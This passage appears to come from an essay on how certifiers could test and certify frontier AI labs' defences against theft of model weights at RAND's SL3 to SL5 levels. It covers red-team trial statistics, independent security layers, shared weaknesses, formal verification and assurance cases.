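Lab X's exercise concerned SL3, where a well-funded team of ten can roughly stand in for a criminal gang. An OC5 operation may have 1,000 people, several years and skills far ahead of public knowledge, so no team a lab could hire can stand in for it. A hired team's failed attack is therefore little evidence that the lab could stop an OC5 operation.

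More trials wouldn't solve this problem. Suppose two labs have the same defences, except that one uses an encryption program with a flaw that only a single state knows about. Commercial red teams would fail at both labs, whether the certifier ran 29 trials or 29,000, but the state could get into the one with the flawed program at any time. RAND gives many examples of states that developed new kinds of attack years or decades before anyone else discovered them. RAND also gives eight of its 38 attack methods the lowest score for the three weaker classes of attacker but a higher score for OC4 or OC5, so testers who imitate a gang have little reason to try them.

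### Extrapolating from weaker attackers

A successful attack by a weak team counts against a lab at the higher levels too. But to draw a conclusion from failed attacks, the certifier needs a rule for converting one attacker's effort into another's.

The simplest rule is the exponential curve from the research on attackers' effort, on which only total hours matter. An OC5 operation, with about 6.2 million hours of labour, then equals 600 OC3 operations. To keep the OC5 operation's chance of success to 20 percent, the lab would have to keep each OC3 operation's chance to about 0.037 percent, since 0.99963⁶⁰⁰ is about 0.8. Showing this with 95 percent confidence would take about 8,000 clean OC3 trials and cost $8 billion. For OC4, it would take about 270 trials. Even these numbers are too low, because the rule treats an hour of a commercial tester's work as equal to an hour by someone who knows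 about the secret flaw.

A certifier can learn more by giving red teams increasing amounts of help until they succeed. Some teams might start with one granted software flaw, others with two, and others with two flaws and an administrator's account. If teams with two advantages never steal the weights and teams with five usually do, the certifier can report that a theft takes about three to five advantages at once. People who know how intelligence agencies work can then estimate how often an agency would have that many. That estimate is still a judgement, but it is easier to make than a guess about whether a whole state operation would succeed. It can also be wrong if the agency has a kind of advantage that the certifier didn't think to grant.

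### When a level replaces the security it describes

Some critics object to formal levels regardless of how the certifier tests them. The sceptic in the online discussion of AI security, who had worked with formal security standards, had seen organisations ask for a high level of assurance, refuse the only measures that could provide it, then adopt a much weaker substitute and treat it as equivalent. A named level with a list of measures makes this easier, because a lab can get credit for completing the list.

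In *On AI Security*, Schneier (2026) describes how software security moved over 30 years from penetration testing, through analysis of code and design, to standards for how companies develop software. Schneier writes that a similar approach will probably help with AI but won't produce a "security meter". If that is right, a certificate that reads like a measurement of SL5 would mislead people even if every fact in it were correct.

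The draft SL5 standard contains substitutes of the kind the sceptic describes. It lets labs approve their own secure buildings and replaces government security clearances with a company's own vetting. Thiergart and colleagues list as open questions whether private vetting is sufficient and whether self-certification provides meaningful assurance. A certificate should repeat these doubts, since a reader who sees only "SL5" won't know about them.

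The critics' charge is weaker against attack tests than against checklists, because testers can show that a substitute doesn't work. But they can show this only if they are capable enough to defeat it, which is the original problem.

### Testing one layer at a time

Testers who can't imitate a whole state operation may still be able to test a single defence thoroughly. RAND asks for two independent security layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. The number grows because RAND expects attackers at SL3 to occasionally know of a software flaw that defenders don't, attackers at SL4 to know of many, and attackers at SL5 to find new ones quickly.

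Each layer has to hold even if all the others have fallen, so its testers receive for free whatever a state would have gained by defeating the others. RAND doesn't specify what the layers should be, but a lab that claims SL4 might have these four:

| Layer | What it does | What its testers receive | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying controls | Two people must approve every copy | A researcher's account, with no encryption, output limit or alarms in the way | Login system, administrators |
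| Protected chips | Weights stay encrypted outside the chips | Full control of the surrounding servers | Chip maker, signing keys |
| Output limit | Hardware restricts how fast data can leave | Unencrypted weights inside the protected room | Equipment supplier, installers |
| Alarms and response | Staff notice a theft and cut the connection | Unencrypted weights and a fast connection | Login system, records of activity |

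If testers fail in all 14 trials against each layer, the certifier can be 95 percent confident that they would defeat each layer at most 20 percent of the time. A thief has to defeat all four layers. If the layers fail independently, the chance of a thief doing so is at most 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.16 percent. Showing this takes 56 trials against single layers, compared with about 1,870 against the whole system.

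RAND's rule that one failure fails the system makes these tests hard to pass. If testers had a 1 percent chance of defeating each layer in any trial, a lab with four layers would pass all 56 trials only 57 percent of the time. A lab with eight layers would pass all 112 of its trials 32 percent of the time, even though the extra layers make it safer.

### What the multiplication assumes

Without the assumption of independence, the tests show only that the chance of defeating all four layers is at most 20 percent, because it can't be higher than the chance of defeating any one of them. The reduction from 20 to 0.16 percent comes entirely from the assumption.

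Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the lab has one weakness that defeats all four layers, such as an administrator who can switch them all off. Otherwise, each layer fails independently 20 percent of the time, as the next table assumes, so the chance that all four fail is 0.2⁴, or 0.0016. The total chance of theft is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0016, or about 5 percent.

| Layers | Chance of theft if layers are independent | With a 1% chance of a shared weakness | With a 5% chance of a shared weakness |
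|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 1.2% | 5.2% |
| 8 | 0.0003% | 1.0% | 5.0% |

If there is a 5 percent chance of a shared weakness, going from four layers to eight hardly changes the total risk. Reducing that chance to 1 percent cuts the total risk by more than three-quarters. Running more trials may not reveal whether such a weakness exists. A good team might find it if it knew where to look, but even a thousand teams would miss a weakness that only a state knew about.

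Extra layers are more useful if the testers were simply weaker than the real attacker. If a state defeats each layer 60 percent of the time instead of 20 percent, and the layers are independent, it gets through four layers 13 percent of the time and eight layers 1.7 percent of the time.

Layers can also fail together without sharing a component, because the same skilled attackers do well against each one. Suppose half of all attackers defeat each layer 35 percent of the time and the other half only 5 percent, so the average is still 20 percent. The chance that a randomly chosen attacker defeats all four layers is then 0.75 percent, almost five times the figure for independent layers.

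### Looking for shared weaknesses

A certifier can start by listing what each layer depends on, including software, suppliers, passwords, buildings and people. In the example above, the copying controls and the alarms both rely on the login system, so someone who controls that system might approve a copy and erase the record of it.

Shared dependencies aren't always visible from outside. Thiergart and colleagues note that on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which many labs use to run AI models, memory protection and code checking both depend on a secure area in a separate processor. A lab that counted the AI chip and that processor as two layers might have only one. Nvidia's published threat model also excludes physical attacks, which an SL5 system must withstand.

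Exercises can test some of these links directly. Suppose testers starting from scratch defeat the alarms in 4 of 20 trials, but testers who have just broken the copying controls defeat them in 12 of 20, because they picked up useful passwords on the way. If testers break the copying controls 20 percent of the time, the chance of defeating both layers is about 12 percent (0.2 × 0.6), compared with 4 percent if the layers were independent. The number of pairs to check rises from six with four layers to 28 with eight.

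Buying from different suppliers makes shared flaws less likely. The draft SL5 standard requires at least two encryption devices from different manufacturers, in series, on every connection between facilities. This follows a rule of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence agency. Two manufacturers could still use the same software library, so a reviewer has to check what is inside the devices as well as who made them. The draft also quotes a warning from the American government's security catalogue that variety can add complexity and lead to mistakes.

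### Evidence that doesn't come from attacks

**Design review** can show whether every route to the weights passes through all the layers. If a forgotten backup bypasses them, the calculation for the layers is irrelevant. RAND's approach at SL4 is to remove enough features and connections that people can comprehensively check the remaining critical parts, often by hand. A reviewer can look for flaws that testers had no time to exploit, but can't recognise a kind of attack that only a state knows about.

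**Formal verification** uses mathematical proof to show that a design meets an exact specification for every possible input, so it covers attacks that no tester has tried, as long as the specification rules them out. For SL5, RAND asks for it on the hardware components critical to protecting the weights. Thiergart and colleagues also suggest verifying small programs on the AI chips so that an attacker can't combine permitted operations to get the weights out.

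In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes that DARPA, the American defence research agency, create a verification programme specifically for frontier AI systems. A leading lab's code can run to billions of lines, so for now it is more realistic to prove a few critical parts correct than to prove everything. A proof also covers only the design, and a factory may build something different. The draft standard asks labs to test a sample of AI chips before accepting them, but if an attacker has altered 10 chips out of 100,000, a random sample of 300 has only a 3 percent chance of including one, and an altered chip might still pass the test.

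**Limits on outgoing data** depend less on the attacker's skill, because no hacker can send data through a cable faster than the cable allows. The draft standard treats such a limit as a last barrier that should hold even if nobody notices the theft, but it doesn't specify a number. The number matters because at RAND's SL5 figure of 50 gigabytes a month for an isolated network, a one-terabyte model compressed to 250 gigabytes could leave in five months, while a model ten times larger would take more than four years. The 50 gigabytes include disks and documents that people carry out, and several people have to approve each transfer, so a thief would also have to deceive them. RAND's SL4 limit of 5 percent of the weights per year still applies to network connections.

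RAND's experts disagreed sharply about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and easy to combine with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and disruptive. Red teams can help settle part of this disagreement by searching for a way around the limit, such as a second cable or a radio signal. Exercises should also cover authorised transfers. Under the draft standard, larger transfers between protected areas travel on encrypted disks, so an attacker might steal a disk in transit and look for the key elsewhere.

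### What the SL5 draft requires of testers

The draft contains no red-team requirement of its own. Most of its material on penetration testing is quoted from the government's catalogue. The quoted text requires an organisation to test whether data can get out but lets it decide how often, and Thiergart and colleagues don't set a frequency. Their own additions on testing mostly concern hardware, such as checks for counterfeit parts. They also require software that runs next to the weights to undergo testing suited to state attackers, but they don't describe the tests.

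This gap may be temporary, because the draft covers only measures that labs must plan years ahead. The remaining requirements will build on Impact Level 6, a baseline from the US defence department. According to MATS, a research fellowship programme, Thiergart's group offers fellows work on red-teaming frameworks and standards for SL5, among other projects. The group also plans to work with frontier labs to build a prototype SL5 data centre, where fellows could physically test the components.

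A prototype needn't hold real weights, so testers could drill into its hardware or disable its alarms without putting any weights at risk. If labs later built data centres with the same components, some of the results would carry over, as they do for mass-produced safes. The staff and suppliers of each real site would still need separate tests.

### Government teams

Nevo, first author on RAND's 2024 report, argues that commercial penetration testing can't replicate the techniques of state attackers. He proposes quarterly exercises led by the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA. The teams would use previously unknown software flaws, physical break-ins, deception and insider credentials. Labs would have to fix critical weaknesses quickly.

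Such teams come closer to OC4 and OC5 than any commercial firm, and they could also advise a certifier on how many flaws to grant other testers. They wouldn't remove the need for judgement, for several reasons:

- Even if every exercise attacked the same lab, four a year would take three and a half years to reach 14 trials, and the required repairs would change the system in between.
- An agency has a reason to hold back its best methods. RAND notes that using a widely applicable software flaw risks exposing it, which would make it useless for other operations.
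- American agencies know their own methods best, and another state may have different ones.
- The details would probably be secret, so the public would have to trust a short statement.

A lab would also have to let its own government attack it. RAND warns that weights are much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services use state power against domestic targets. A lab that worries about this could insist that the exercise use dummy weights and an independent control team.

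The government could help with more than attacks. According to the draft standard, the government and its contractors can use encryption devices certified to a higher level than the draft requires of labs. Thiergart and colleagues also suggest that adequate vetting of staff might require classified contracts, information sharing or new laws.

### Combining the evidence in an assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is safe or secure enough. Engineers use assurance cases in industries such as nuclear power and railways. The argument starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller ones, and gives the evidence and assumptions for each. It can therefore combine exercise results with evidence that no exercise provides.

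Suppose the lab with four layers claims that an OC4 operation has at most a 10 percent chance of stealing its weights within a year. The claim excludes armed attacks, military seizure, leverage over the lab and access that its leaders approve. All the figures are invented.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Estimated chance of theft if the claim is wrong | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every route passes through all four layers | Design review, search for extra copies | 3% | Judgement |
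| No shared weakness defeats all four | List of dependencies, different suppliers, proofs for critical parts | 5% | Judgement |
| OC4 attackers can't defeat the layers one by one | 56 clean trials, with the limit for each layer raised from 20% to 40% | 2.6% | Trials and judgement |
| **Total** | | **10.6%** | |

The reviewers estimated a 3 percent chance that a bypass exists and a 5 percent chance that a shared weakness exists, and the calculation cautiously assumes that an attacker would find either one. For the third claim, the reviewers doubled the testers' limit to 0.4 because a state is stronger than the testers, which gives 0.4⁴, or 2.6 percent. With these figures, the lab narrowly misses its target.

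More trials against the layers wouldn't help much. Even if each layer were individually unbeatable, the other two risks would still add up to 8 percent. If the lab instead removed a shared dependency and the reviewers lowered their estimate from 5 percent to 3 percent, the total would fall to 8.6 percent and the lab would pass.

The case also shows how much the result depends on judgement. Without the adjustment for stronger attackers, the trials contribute only 0.16 of the 10.6 percentage points, and even that assumes independence. The other 10.4 points come from the reviewers' judgement. If their estimates of the chance of a shared weakness ranged from 2 to 15 percent, the total would range from 7.6 to 20.6 percent. A certifier should publish that range, because readers couldn't see the disagreement from a single number.

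Assurance cases can be biased because the people who write them usually want the claim to succeed. They may choose favourable evidence or set a judgement just low enough to pass. To keep the case from becoming a formality, the certifier could pay a separate team to try to refute it, and require the lab to state in advance what would overturn each part. For example, the discovery of an unknown copy of the weights would overturn the first claim in the table.

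### Stop at SL3 or certify higher?

Certificates should arguably stop at SL3. Experts agreed much more about what the three weaker classes of attacker can do than about OC4 and OC5, and private testers can have roughly the resources of a criminal gang. If the SL4 figure is nearly all judgement, readers who see certificates for SL3 and SL4 side by side will probably still assume that both have the same kind of evidence behind them. That mistake might encourage a lab to build a model whose theft would be disastrous. Labs could still run exercises against higher levels, but only to find weaknesses.

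The argument for certifying the higher levels is that people have to make decisions about state attackers anyway. Thiergart and colleagues designed their standard mainly for a lab that is close to automating AI research, and the SL5 Task Force thinks that, without a change of course, labs will probably get to that point before they reach SL5. If no certificate exists by then, governments may have only the lab's own assurances. RAND also defines SL5 by what someone could plausibly claim, so a well-examined assurance case fits the definition better than a measured success rate would.

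The argument for stopping at SL3 is stronger for a certificate that gives a single probability, at least until government teams take part. Certifiers could honestly issue an SL4 certificate if it reported test results separately from judgement. For the invented lab, it would state that testers failed to defeat any of four layers in 56 trials, that their chance of defeating all four is therefore at most 20 percent, without assuming the layers are independent, and that the estimate for a state attacker is mostly judgement.

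Certifying a lab at SL5 is further away, partly because some of what SL5 requires may not exist yet. RAND's preferred way of protecting models in daily use is a tamper-proof device that can run and adjust a model but can never release its weights. In 2024 RAND knew of no working example. Until someone builds one, testers can attack only prototypes and individual components, and those results cannot certify a lab.
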